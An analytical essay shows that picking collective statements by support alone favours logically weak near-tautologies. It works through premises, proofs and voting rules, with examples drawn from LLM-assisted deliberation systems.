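# Why selecting statements by support alone favours near-tautologies

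## Collective statements, endorsement and logical strength

Groups that want to state a common position often choose the wording by counting support. Suppose an organiser asks 300 people what the minimum wage should be. Some want $12 an hour, others $15 and others $20, and fewer than half support any one figure. Nearly everyone, however, agrees with the statement "the wage should be fair". If the organiser publishes the statement with the most support, it will be that one, which is true of the group's views but doesn't specify a wage that a legislator could write into law.

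This vote is imaginary, but the sentence comes from Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. They use it in a scoring guide for policy proposals as an example of a statement that may have high support and low quality, and they report no vote on it.

Many methods for finding common ground gather candidate statements, record each participant's endorsement of each one (as a yes or no, or a mark on a scale), and keep the statement with the most support. Such methods may favour statements that say almost nothing, because a statement that says less gives people less to object to.

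### From a short list to every possible text

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has mostly dealt with a small set of options fixed before the vote. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. Voters could choose to stay in the European Union or leave it, and no intermediate arrangement could win, however many people might have preferred one. The short list was a limitation, but it also excluded empty options such as "Britain should have a good relationship with Europe".

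Language models remove the need for a list of candidates, because a model can write new ones at any time and predict, from a participant's own words, how that participant would judge them. Fish and colleagues therefore treat every well-formed, on-topic statement as a candidate, which may make the set infinite. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study how to choose one statement from such a set in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, and point out that there is no clear definition of what a voting rule must do to find common ground there.

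Three systems recur in the literature. Polis is a web application where participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). The Habermas Machine drafts many group statements from participants' written opinions, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and returns the winner of that simulated election (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, 2026). Generative social choice, the framework of Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to write and select a slate, meaning several statements that together represent a group.

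### Statements as sets of possible cases

"Saying less" needs an exact meaning. Suppose there are thirty possible cases, one for each whole-dollar minimum wage from $1 to $30 an hour. A statement about the minimum wage allows some of these cases and rules out the others, and for the purposes of logic the statement is the set of cases it allows.

| Statement | Cases it allows | Cases it rules out |
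|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should be $15 | 1 | 29 |
| The minimum wage should be $15 or $18 | 2 | 28 |
| The minimum wage should be at least $15 | 16 | 14 |
| The minimum wage should be more than $1 | 29 | 1 |
| The minimum wage should be $15 or some other amount | 30 | 0 |

One statement entails another when the second holds in every case where the first holds. In the picture, the first set lies wholly inside the second. Each line of the table entails every line below it. For example, if the wage is set at $15, it is also set at $15 or $18, and at no less than $15. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) express the same relation in terms of consistency: a sentence follows from others exactly when its negation cannot be true together with them.

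Philosophers usually require more of logical consequence than that the conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example that water is H2O in every possible world. Because it took a scientific discovery to find this out, most accounts deny that "this is H2O" follows from "this is water" by logic alone. Similarly, a participant may accept one collective statement without noticing that another must then also be true.

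Logical weakening replaces a statement with one that it entails. A drafter can do this by adding an alternative with "or", widening a range, or dropping part of a demand. For example, the scoring guide of Ravi and colleagues contains a proposal for an $18 minimum wage, a tax on the top 1% to pay for it, and stipends for small businesses. Removing the tax and the stipends weakens the proposal. Replacing the $18 figure with a demand for any minimum wage higher than today's weakens it further, provided that today's is below $18.

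The content of a statement is how much it rules out. Weakening a statement never increases its content, because the weaker version still allows every case the original allowed. Counting in cents would change the numbers in the table but not the order of the lines. Not every pair of statements can be ordered by weakening. "The wage should be $15" and "the wage should be $20" rule out 29 cases each, but neither is a weakening of the other.

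The bottom line of the table is a tautology, a statement true in every possible case, so it rules nothing out. A near-tautology rules out only cases that almost no participant believes or wants. The line above the tautology, "more than $1", is a near-tautology if almost no participant wants a wage of $1. Whether a statement is a near-tautology therefore depends on the group as well as on the words. If a third of the members wanted the lowest wage on the scale, "more than $1" would rule out what they wanted and would not be a near-tautology. A statement can also rule out many cases and still be a near-tautology. "Between $5 and $25" rules out nine of the thirty possible wages, but it is a near-tautology in a group whose members all want something between $10 and $20.

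### Weak, ambiguous, abstract, vague

People call many kinds of statements "vague", and researchers are not much stricter. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) note in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that the property they call ambiguity appears elsewhere as vagueness, specificity and concreteness. The argument about near-tautologies concerns only logical weakness, and it is easy to mistake evidence about another property for evidence for or against it.

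"The minimum wage should be $15 or $18" is weaker than "the minimum wage should be $15", but it is still perfectly precise, because any two readers who understand it will agree on whether it allows a given wage. A disjunction of a hundred exact figures would be weaker still and no less precise.

Ambiguity is disagreement among readers about what a statement implies in particular cases. List and colleagues recount a nineteenth-century court case in New York in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 from a fisherman for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The fisherman's debt depended on whether whale oil counted as fish oil. In the everyday language of the time, sea creatures were fish, but scientists classed whales as mammals. The court took the everyday reading and the inspector won. Neither reading is weak, since each gives a definite verdict on the casks, but the verdicts conflict.

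Dong and colleagues quantify this idea. They give a panel of raters a policy and a set of cases, and ask each rater whether the policy permits each case and whether it prohibits it. From the two answers they compute a verdict between 0 (prohibits) and 1 (permits). If x is the panel's average verdict on a case, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when all the raters give the same clear verdict and 1 when the average is one half. The policy's ambiguity is the mean disagreement over all the cases. By this measure "$15 or $18" should score 0, because every rater should give the same clear verdict on every wage.

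The measure doesn't completely separate ambiguity from weakness, though. If a rater thinks that a policy neither permits nor prohibits a case, the verdict is recorded as one half. If the whole panel thinks so, the case gets the maximum score of 1, even though the raters all agree. Dong and colleagues deliberately count this as ambiguity, since nobody can tell what the policy implies. But a statement that is silent about most cases could also score high for this reason.

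In four Polis conversations, they found no stable positive relation between a statement's ambiguity and its support in both of the opposed opinion groups. This is at most slight evidence against the near-tautology argument, because they studied ambiguity, which is different from logical weakness. The analysis was also correlational, and a language model simulated the raters.

Philosophers use "vagueness" in a narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports that it is widely agreed that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. "A high minimum wage" also has borderline cases, somewhere between $10 and $20. The Open Encyclopedia classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, so the distinction between the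 two is disputed. That dispute does not affect whether a statement is logically weak. "He is tall or he is not tall" contains a vague word, but it has no content and is true wherever anyone draws the line.

Lastly, a statement may be abstract, meaning that it is worded in general terms. Ravi and colleagues put "Hiring should be fair to everyone" on the lowest of their four levels of specificity, among statements anyone could agree with. But an abstract statement can still be strong. "No employer may ever treat two workers differently" mentions no figure, industry or procedure, yet it rules out seniority pay, night-shift bonuses and promotion. Specific wording doesn't guarantee content either. A single concrete number is enough for the third level of the same scale, so "$15 or $18" would presumably score above "the minimum wage should be raised", as would a list of exact figures so long that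 it ruled out almost nothing.

"The wage should be fair" is abstract and has borderline cases, but above all it is ambiguous, which is the word Ravi and colleagues use for it. It may not be logically weak for any particular reader. Someone who thinks only $20 is fair reads it as a demand for $20, someone who thinks only $12 is fair reads it as a demand for $12, and both agree to a strong statement. "The wage should be $12, $15 or $20" could win over the same people because it is logically weak. Everyone reads it the same way, and it allows the figure each of them thinks is fair. The near-tautology argument is about support gained through this kind of weakness.

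### The argument and its three premises

In a small example, Ana wants a higher minimum wage and a tax break for small firms, Ben wants only the higher wage, and Chloe wants only the tax break. Each endorses exactly the statements that hold on their own view.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the wage and give the tax break | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Raise the wage | yes | yes | no | 2 |
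| Raise the wage or give the tax break, or both | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Raise the wage or don't raise it | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

The pattern of answers comes from List and colleagues, who use it to compare ways of combining three perspectives. Here policies replace their letters, and the third line is worked out from the others. Each line entails the next, and support rises as the statements become logically weaker. All three people accept the tautology at the bottom, as any three people would, whatever they wanted.

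Weakening any candidate statement gives its endorsers no reason to withdraw and may win over some people who held back, so its score stays the same or rises. This can be repeated until there is hardly anything left to weaken. If statements that weak are among the candidates, one of them scores at least as well as every stronger statement that implies it. The two may tie, as in the last two lines of the table, but the weaker statement scores higher when the remaining objectors to the stronger one endorse it.

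Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". This is a prediction, but the statements were informative in the small groups, of up to five people, that used the machine. So the argument must depend on at least one premise that does not always hold, and it has three to examine separately.

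The scoring premise is that a statement's score depends only on its endorsements and never falls when an endorsement rises. A count of yes votes and an average rating both satisfy it. In a study by Ravi and colleagues, 44 university students used the Agora platform, which had a leaderboard for predicted support and instructions to maximise it. One student concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". A language model predicted the support from interviews with 90 people, so the remark is about the model's predictions, not about votes. A leaderboard that also gave points for detail would not have satisfied the premise.

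The availability premise is that the candidate set contains very weak statements. The Brexit ballot contained none. A language model could write thousands of them, but sampling from a model yields only what it tends to write. Chooi and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine drew 16 drafts at a time, and a model trained to write useful group statements may seldom produce an empty one.

The weakening premise is that logically weakening a statement never lowers any participant's endorsement of it. This holds for Ana, Ben and Chloe by stipulation. It also holds for the perspectives of List and colleagues, who assume that if a perspective counts some sentences as true, it also counts as true whatever follows from them. The premise may fail for real participants. A woman who wants $15 may well reject "$15 or $30", though it follows from her view, because she fears that a legislature would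 pick the $30. And if the organiser asks how well a statement captures her view, rather than whether she agrees with it, she can give a tautology the lowest mark without contradicting herself.

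## The argument that near-tautologies win

### The premises and the proof

Let A and B be statements, and let uᵢ(A) be participant i's endorsement of A, either as 1 for yes and 0 for no or as any rating on a scale. For n participants, the three premises are as follows.

- Weakening: if A entails B, then uᵢ(B) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every participant i.
- Scoring: the score of A is F(u₁(A), …, uₙ(A)), where F never falls when one of its inputs rises.
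- Availability: the candidates include a tautology, T.

The tautology T holds in every possible case, so any candidate A entails it. By the weakening premise, every participant then endorses T at least as much as A, which means each input to F is at least as high for T as for A. F never falls when an input rises, so score(T) ≥ score(A). Since A was arbitrary, no candidate scores higher than T.

The proof doesn't require comparing marks between participants. They may mark generously or harshly and disagree about everything, as long as each gives a weaker statement at least as high a mark as the stronger one.

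Banning tautologies doesn't remove the problem. The same steps apply whenever one candidate entails another, so a candidate can never score higher than a weaker one it entails. In a finite pool, at least one of the top-scoring candidates therefore entails no weaker candidate.

### Changing how the endorsements are combined

Replacing the average with the minimum or the product of the endorsements doesn't avoid this result, though both give a small minority more protection against being outweighed by a large majority. The minimum, or egalitarian welfare, is the endorsement of the least satisfied participant. The product, or Nash welfare, is zero if even one participant's endorsement is zero. A tautology maximises the sum, the minimum and the product (of endorsements that are never negative) because all three satisfy the scoring premise.

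Suppose three participants rate two exact wages on a scale from 0 to 1. The last line of the table gives the lowest ratings that the weakening premise allows for the disjunction.

| Statement | Ratings | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wage should be $15 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The wage should be $18 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| The wage should be $15 or $18 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

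Neither of the first two statements entails the other, and their ranking depends on the formula. The sum is higher for $15, while the minimum and the product are higher for $18. But no formula ranks either of them above "$15 or $18", although $18 alone has the same minimum as "$15 or $18".

The product works only when endorsements are non-negative. If two participants rate a statement −2 and −3, the product is 6. If the first participant then raises the −2 to −1, the product falls to 3. A score that falls as support rises breaks the scoring premise, but no designer would want one. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use non-negative utilities whenever they compute Nash welfare.

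In one of their methods, Blair and Larson choose a lottery over statements instead of a single statement, picking the one with the highest product of participants' expected utilities. A participant's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the possible statements, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. The argument still applies, because if the weakening premise holds, no participant likes any statement more than T, and an average of utilities cannot exceed the largest of them. A lottery that always returns T therefore gives every participant their highest possible expected utility, and so has the highest product.

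Fish and colleagues use a more flexible rule, asking a language model for the statement that maximises the r-th highest utility within a group. If r is the size of the group, this is the lowest utility of any member, and they describe the answer as a "lowest common denominator". If r is 1, the answer may suit one member perfectly and nobody else. Changing r is supposed to move the answer between broad and precise statements, but under the weakening premise a tautology is a correct answer for every value of r. However, the framework does not assume that premise. It allows any real-valued utilities, and they interpret a utility as how accurately and completely a statement captures a person's viewpoint, which a tautology would presumably do badly.

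### Ties at full support

The proof shows that no candidate scores higher than the tautology, but others may score just as high. Suppose a city has closed a bridge and will reopen it in spring (case w1), summer (w2), autumn (w3) or winter (w4). Dana considers only w1 possible, Elif only w2, and Finn both w1 and w2. Each endorses exactly the statements that hold in every case they consider possible.

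A statement either allows or rules out each of the four cases, so there are sixteen statements, counting the contradiction that rules out everything.

| Which of w1 and w2 the statement allows | Number of statements | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3 |
| Only one | 8 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |

The strongest statement with full support is {w1, w2}, or "the bridge will reopen in spring or summer", which is informative because it rules out half the year. The other three statements with full support are "not in winter", "not in autumn" and the tautology "in one of the four seasons". All four have the same endorsements, so no score computed from endorsements alone can separate them, and the outcome depends on how the organiser breaks ties. A random draw returns "spring or summer" one time in four and the tautology equally often. Always choosing the strongest tied statement would return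 "spring or summer". Fish and colleagues let their query break ties arbitrarily.

More generally, let K be the set of cases that at least one participant considers possible. A statement has full support exactly when it allows every case in K, so the strongest such statement is K itself. If k cases lie outside K, then 2ᵏ statements tie with full support. The tautology is the only one exactly when k is 0, so that every case is considered possible by somebody. In this example, adding two residents, one expecting autumn and the other winter, would make k 0.

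This is more likely in large groups. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of considering some unlikely case possible, independently of the others. In a group of three, there is a 97% chance that nobody does, in which case a unanimous statement can rule it out. In a group of 300, that chance is only about 5%.

Choosing the strongest tied statement doesn't guarantee a useful one either. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026), a study of how to find the areas of widest approval in an online discussion, gives the hypothetical example of a conversation about AI development where everybody approves the statement "Historically most progress on AI has been made in academia". That isn't a tautology, because history could have gone otherwise, but it does little to settle what developers should do now. The paper therefore looks for high approval on the salient parts of a discussion. A logically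 stronger statement isn't necessarily more salient. If everyone in the bridge example also accepted that the bridge is older than the town hall, the strongest unanimous statement would include that fact too.

### Voting with logical consequences

The four tied statements are exactly those that all three residents accept. Gärdenfors (2006), in *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences*, studies when a group has to rely on this kind of unanimity. In his model, each voter approves of, disapproves of or abstains on every proposition. A voter who approves of a proposition also approves of everything that follows from it, which is the weakening premise for yes-or-no endorsements. A voter who approves of two propositions also approves of their conjunction. Gärdenfors asks which voting methods give a collective view that meets the same two requirements.

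Majority voting meets the first condition. Everyone who approves a proposition also approves its consequences, so each consequence has at least as large a majority. It fails the second, as Gärdenfors illustrates with a court case. Three jurors must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the client broke it, and the client is liable if both are true. One juror accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only that the client broke it, and the third accepts both. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, but only one juror holds the client liable.

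Gärdenfors also assumes that the method works for every logically coherent pattern of votes and accepts whatever all the voters approve. Its verdict on a proposition may depend only on who approves that proposition and who approves its negation, and the collective view must be consistent. There must also be infinitely many propositions, so that each one (apart from tautologies and contradictions) has another that is logically independent of it. From these assumptions he proves that, with finitely many voters, the method is an oligarchy, meaning that there is a smallest group whose joint approval is always enough for the collective to accept a proposition. If the method treats all voters alike, that group includes every voter, so only unanimous approval guarantees acceptance.

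The main step of the proof uses logical weakening. Suppose that the collective always accepts a proposition if everyone in group A approves it, and likewise for group B. Now suppose that the people who belong to both groups approve x. Pick a proposition y that is independent of x, and let the rest of A approve y and the rest of B approve not-y. Votes on y cannot change the verdict on x. Everyone in A approves "x or y" and everyone in B approves "x or not-y", so the collective must accept both. Together they entail x, so the collective also accepts x, which means that approval by the overlap of A and B is enough on its own.

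If any two of three voters were enough for the collective to accept a proposition, the one voter shared by two different pairs would also be enough. The remaining pair doesn't include this voter, so the overlap between them is empty, and the collective would have to accept every proposition that no one approves, including contradictions. Majority rule therefore cannot satisfy all of the conditions.

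The bridge example has only sixteen propositions, so Gärdenfors's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the simplest method that meets his conditions on the collective view is to accept exactly what everybody accepts, and this gives the four tied statements. Since the method accepts all four, it needs no tie-break, and their joint content is that of the strongest, "spring or summer". The theorem therefore supports unanimity more than tautologies, and unanimity leaves little content when people disagree widely. Gärdenfors discusses deliberation as one response, since voters who persuade one another before they vote may all accept more.

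### Voters who rule nothing out

The ties depended on Dana, Elif and Finn being certain that the bridge would not reopen in autumn or winter. Suppose they instead report credences, meaning how probable they think each statement is, and none of them gives any season a probability of zero. Dana gives the four seasons, in order, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Elif gives them 0.07, 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01, and Finn gives them 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01.

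| The bridge will reopen | Dana | Elif | Finn | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in spring or summer | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.913 |
| in any season but autumn | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.941 |
| in any season but winter | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.970 |
| in one of the four seasons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The tautology is now the only winner, whichever formula the organiser uses. Every other statement rules out at least one season, and each resident gives that season some probability, so their credence in the statement is below 1. The same result holds even if Dana is the only resident who gives every season some probability. Her credence in any statement other than the tautology is below 1, so that statement's mean, minimum and product are also below 1.

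But the margins in the table are small. If the residents had to round their answers to a whole number from 0 to 10, they would give all four statements a 10, and the statements would tie again.

If there are infinitely many candidates and none is a tautology, there may be no best statement. Suppose the candidates are "within one year", "within two years" and so on, and every resident gives some probability to each later year. The mean credence then rises with each added year, so every statement scores lower than the next.

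The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a statement becomes less probable as it says more. He later gave the example that "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has at least as much content as "it will rain on Friday" and cannot be more probable. In general, for statements a and b, p(ab) ≤ p(a) and Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(a), where p is probability and Ct is content. One of the measures of content he used is 1 − p(a), so a tautology, which has probability 1, has content 0. Anyone who wants above all to be probably right should therefore say very little, and preferably nothing. Popper remarked that palmists and soothsayers make predictions so cautious and imprecise that they are very likely to come true.

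He concluded that scientists should look for theories that say a lot and then try hard to refute them, rather than aim for the most probable theory. He meant logical probability, which depends on what a statement says and not on how confident anybody is. But his argument applies exactly to a vote that scores statements by mean credence. The average of several people's probabilities obeys the laws of probability, so we can treat the mean as the group's probability for the statement. If content is 1 minus this probability, a statement's support and content always add up to 1, so maximising one minimises the other.

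By this measure, "in spring or summer" has a content of only 0.03, even though it rules out half the year. It is a near-tautology for these three residents because they already disbelieve almost all of what it rules out. An engineer who expected the work to last until winter would find it highly informative. A high mean credence thus means that the participants doubt little of a statement, which may still be quite informative to somebody outside the group.

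### How support falls as a proposal grows

Most proposals make several demands at once. Suppose a proposal has m clauses, each participant accepts each clause with probability 0.8, independently of the other clauses, and people endorse a proposal only if they accept all of it. The expected share of participants who endorse it is then 0.8^m.

| Number of clauses | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
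| Expected support | 100% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

In this model, expected support rises each time a drafter deletes a clause. Even one clause brings support down to 80%, so a drafter who needs 90% must delete every clause. The resulting proposal demands nothing and rules nothing out, so it is a tautology.

How fast support falls as clauses are added depends on whether the same people object to each one. Suppose a fifth of the group rejects each clause. If it is always the same fifth, support is 80% whether the statement has one clause or ten. If a different fifth rejects each clause, five clauses leave no supporters. With three clauses, support can be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Adding a clause never raises support, but in a group whose members mostly agree or disagree as blocs, a detailed proposal may lose little more support than a brief one.

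The clauses also need not be equally popular. If 99% of people accept each of three independent clauses, 97% accept all three. Someone choosing from a long list of clauses could produce a long document with almost full support by keeping only the clauses that hardly anyone disputes.

The same multiplication applies to people. If a group adopts a clause only when every member accepts it, and each member independently accepts it with probability 0.8, a group of five adopts it 33% of the time and a group of twenty about 1% of the time. Under a unanimity rule like the one Gärdenfors's theorem leads to, a larger group adopts fewer clauses.

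A drafter can also reduce a proposal's content without removing a clause. Popper used orbits to distinguish a statement's universality from its precision. "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" entails "all orbits of planets are ellipses", because planets are heavenly bodies and a circle is a kind of ellipse. Similarly, a drafter can weaken "every employer should pay at least $15" to "every large employer should pay at least $12", which binds fewer firms to a lower minimum.

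Blair and Larson's utilities resemble the clause model but need not satisfy the weakening premise. A language model stands in for each participant, and the participant's utility for a text is the probability that their model would write it. This probability is a product with one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word). No factor is greater than 1, so continuing an unfinished text can never raise the product. But the last factor is the probability of stopping at that point, which may be tiny after two or three words, so a short finished text can score below a longer one. Tokens also differ from clauses, because deleting a token such as "not" can reverse a statement instead of weakening it. A model standing in for someone who wants $15 would probably be less likely to write "$15 or some other amount" than "$15", even though "$15" implies it.

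### Wider searches and finite pools

Adding candidates to a pool never lowers its best score. A new candidate may be a compromise that nobody had thought of, with more support than the old candidates and just as much content, which is what Fish and colleagues hope to gain from language models. But if the three premises hold, no compromise can score higher than the tautology, and a search for higher scores can easily move towards it by joining candidates with "or". Joining two candidates this way produces a statement that scores at least as well as the better of the two. If each alternative in a list is acceptable to an independent 20% of people, and people endorse the list when they accept at least one alternative, then a list of one has 20% support, a list of five has 67% and a list of twenty has 99%.

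A small pool may not contain a weaker version of any candidate. If the candidates are "$12", "$15" and "$20", none entails another, so the weakening premise does not help determine which one wins.

Chooi and colleagues model the candidates as independent random draws from a fixed distribution, such as a language model's output for a given prompt. The Habermas Machine runs four simulated votes, each on a different set of 16 drafts, and the participants then rank the four winners, which makes 64 drafts in all. Chooi and colleagues ask whether so few drafts are enough to find common ground. The near-tautology argument depends on how likely such a pool is to contain an almost empty draft. If a share q of a model's output is almost empty, the chance of at least one such draft among N is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. The values of q in the table are invented.

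| Share of almost empty drafts | 16 drafts | 64 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 10% |

When N is much smaller than 1/q, a pool of N drafts will usually contain no empty draft. An informative winner from 64 drafts is therefore weak evidence against the weakening premise, since there may have been no empty draft to beat it. The same model and prompt could give a different result with 10,000 drafts. If q is zero, however, no number of drafts will produce an empty one.

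A designer can keep q low by choosing a suitable prompt. In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues describe a randomly chosen voter to the language model and ask it to answer from that person's perspective. The candidates are then individual opinions, and few people would express theirs as a tautology. Blair and Larson limit the candidates token by token. At each step, their search considers only a fixed number of next tokens, such as those with the highest probability under a base language model, and it stops at a maximum length. One of their small tests allowed three tokens at each of four steps, which gave only 81 possible texts.

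*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to the work of Fish and colleagues, sets a minimum length for statements "to ensure that meaningful statements get added to the slate". Length is a poor guide to content, since "the minimum wage will either go up next year or fail to go up" has fourteen words and rules out nothing. The paper's prompt is probably more effective. It asks the model for a strong opinion with a single clear stance and a very high level of detail. It also tells the model not to list multiple viewpoints, which discourages it from joining rival positions with "or".

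## What a voter may mean by endorsing a statement

Whether the weakening premise holds depends on what people mean when they endorse a statement. Suppose Gwen wants a minimum wage of $15 and reads "the wage should be $15 or $30". She might ask whether this is true, whether she could live with it, whether it describes her opinion, whether adopting it would be good, or whether it rules out what she dreads. The answers can differ, and she can't tell which question to answer from a ballot that offers only "agree" and "disagree".

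| What Gwen means by endorsing S | How she marks S | Can weakening S lower her mark? |
|---|---|---|
| S is probably true | higher, the more probable she thinks it | no |
| S is compatible with my view | yes, if S allows a case she could accept | no |
| S captures my view | higher, the closer S is to her exact position | yes |
| S would be good to bring about | higher, the better the outcome she expects from it | yes |
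| S excludes what I fear | yes, if S allows no case she fears | yes |

A single counterexample is enough to refute the premise for a given reading.

### Probable truth and compatibility

If A entails B, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A). In particular, P(A or B) ≥ P(A). The premise therefore holds if Gwen reports her credence. It also holds if she votes yes whenever her credence reaches some threshold, such as 0.8, because if her credence in A reaches the threshold, so does her credence in anything A entails.

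Gwen, however, would not fit Gärdenfors's theorem, which assumes that voters approve the conjunction of any two propositions they approve. If she gives two independent claims a credence of 0.85 each, she votes for both, but her credence in their conjunction is about 0.72, so she votes against it. The near-tautology argument still applies to her because it does not assume that voters approve such conjunctions.

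For the second reading, let V be the set of cases a voter could accept. A statement is compatible with the voter's view if it allows at least one case in V. Weakening a statement only adds to the cases it allows, so a compatible statement stays compatible, and the premise holds again.

This test is less strict than the one in the bridge example, where the residents endorsed only statements that held in every case they considered possible. Suppose three people could accept wages of $12 to $16, $14 to $20 and $15 to $18. All three find "the wage should be $15" compatible with their views, so a completely specific statement can tie with the tautology at full support even when the weakening premise holds. Under the stricter test, none of them would endorse it, and the strongest unanimous statement would be "between $12 and $20". But compatibility is only modest support, since the first person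 would also endorse "$12" and "$16", which contradict "$15" and each other.

### Capturing a view

A viewpoint rating is an answer to "how well does this statement capture your view?" Experiments on generative social choice ask participants similar questions. Suppose a voter gives the highest rating to a statement of exactly their own position, V, and a lower rating to everything else. Unless V is a tautology, a drafter can weaken it, and the voter will rate the weaker statement lower, so the weakening premise fails.

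To see the whole curve, suppose that Gwen would accept $14, $15 or $16, and that her rating is the number of cases both S and V allow divided by the number at least one allows.

| The wage should be | Gwen's viewpoint rating |
|---|---|
| $15 | 0.33 |
| $14, $15 or $16 | 1.00 |
| at least $14 | 0.18 |
| any amount from $1 to $30 | 0.10 |

Weakening a statement raises her rating until the statement matches her view, then lowers it. The formula is only an illustration, but any rating with a single peak at V has the same consequence.

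Viewpoint ratings penalise tautologies, but a fairly weak statement can still win. Suppose three people want exactly $12, $15 and $20 respectively. By the same formula, they rate "$15" at 0, 1 and 0, and each rates "$12, $15 or $20" at one third. Both statements total 1, but the list has the higher minimum rating, so an egalitarian rule would choose it. The tautology gets only one thirtieth from each person. The list is weaker than any of the three demands, but it still rules out 27 of the 30 wages.

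### Desirability

Participants may instead ask how good it would be if the statement came true. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, has a theory of this. Its central quantity is the desirability of a proposition, which is the average value of the ways in which it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

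Let A be "the wage will be $15" and B "the wage will be $30". Suppose Gwen gives A a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.2, and B a desirability of −5 and a probability of 0.3. Then

des(A or B) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5)) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

She would be delighted to learn that the wage will be $15. Learning only that it will be $15 or $30 would barely please her, because she thinks $30 is more likely. Weakening A to this disjunction lowers its desirability from 10 to 1, so the premise fails. But weakening B to the same disjunction raises its desirability from −5 to 1. An average lies between the values being averaged, so adding an alternative with "or" makes a statement less desirable if the alternative is worse and more desirable if it is better.

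Jeffrey sets the desirability of a tautology at zero, since learning it is neither good news nor bad. For Gwen, the other wages have a combined probability of 0.5, so their average desirability must be −1 to give 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If a drafter weakens "$15" to "$15 or $30" and then to "some amount", the statement's desirability to her falls from 10 to 1 to 0.

Blumberg and Hawthorne (2021) note in *Inheritance*, a paper on the logic of obligation, that if an agent could make a proposition true in several ways, the probabilities must also cover what the agent would do. So Gwen can't judge "$15 or $30" without some view of what the legislature would do with it. Two voters with the same values may therefore mark it differently because one trusts the legislature more.

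The next two results are not Jeffrey's. They are derived here from his averaging rule.

The first concerns an organiser who adds up desirabilities, in a group that agrees on all the probabilities. Let U(w) be the sum of all the voters' desirabilities for a single case w. The total for a statement S is then

Σᵢ desᵢ(S) = Σ P(w)U(w) / P(S),

where the sum on the right runs over the cases that S allows. This is an average of U over those cases, so it cannot exceed the highest U among them. A statement that allows only the case with the highest U therefore has the highest total of all. This is the opposite extreme from a tautology, since the winner is maximally specific. If the voters also care about the starting date and the penalties for employers, it specifies those too.

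As an example, suppose only three wages are possible and everyone gives $12, $15 and $20 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| The wage will be | Hugo | Iris | Jon | Sum | Voters at zero or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | 1 |
| $15 | −2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| $20 | −7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| $15 or $20 | −4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| $12, $15 or $20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The exact figure of $15 has the highest total, 7. Adding $20 as an alternative lowers it to 5, and adding $12 as well lowers it to zero.

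The result does require shared probabilities. Suppose Kim wants $15 and Lars wants $20. Each gives their own figure a desirability of 10 and the other −10, and thinks their own figure is nine times as likely as the other. Both then give "$15 or $20" a desirability of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, for a total of 16, while either figure alone totals zero. They read the disjunction the same way but support it for opposite reasons, because each expects their own figure to be chosen once it is adopted.

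The second result concerns approval votes. Suppose the organiser asks people whether each statement would leave them "no worse off than now", where "now" means their present prospects, with a desirability of zero. The tautology also has a desirability of zero for everybody, so everybody approves it and no statement can get more votes. In the table it has three approvals and nothing else has more than two. Yet the weakening premise is false for these voters. For example, Iris approves "$15", but weakening it to "$12 or $15" lowers its desirability to her from 6 to −0.25, so she withdraws her approval. The weakening premise is sufficient for the tautology to win, but this case shows that it isn't necessary.

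If the organiser instead asks whether a statement would make people better off than now, the tautology gets no votes. "Now" here means the voters' prospects, not today's law. The distinction matters because someone who expects the law to get worse would consider "the wage will be something or other" worse than keeping the present wage.

### Fears and permissions

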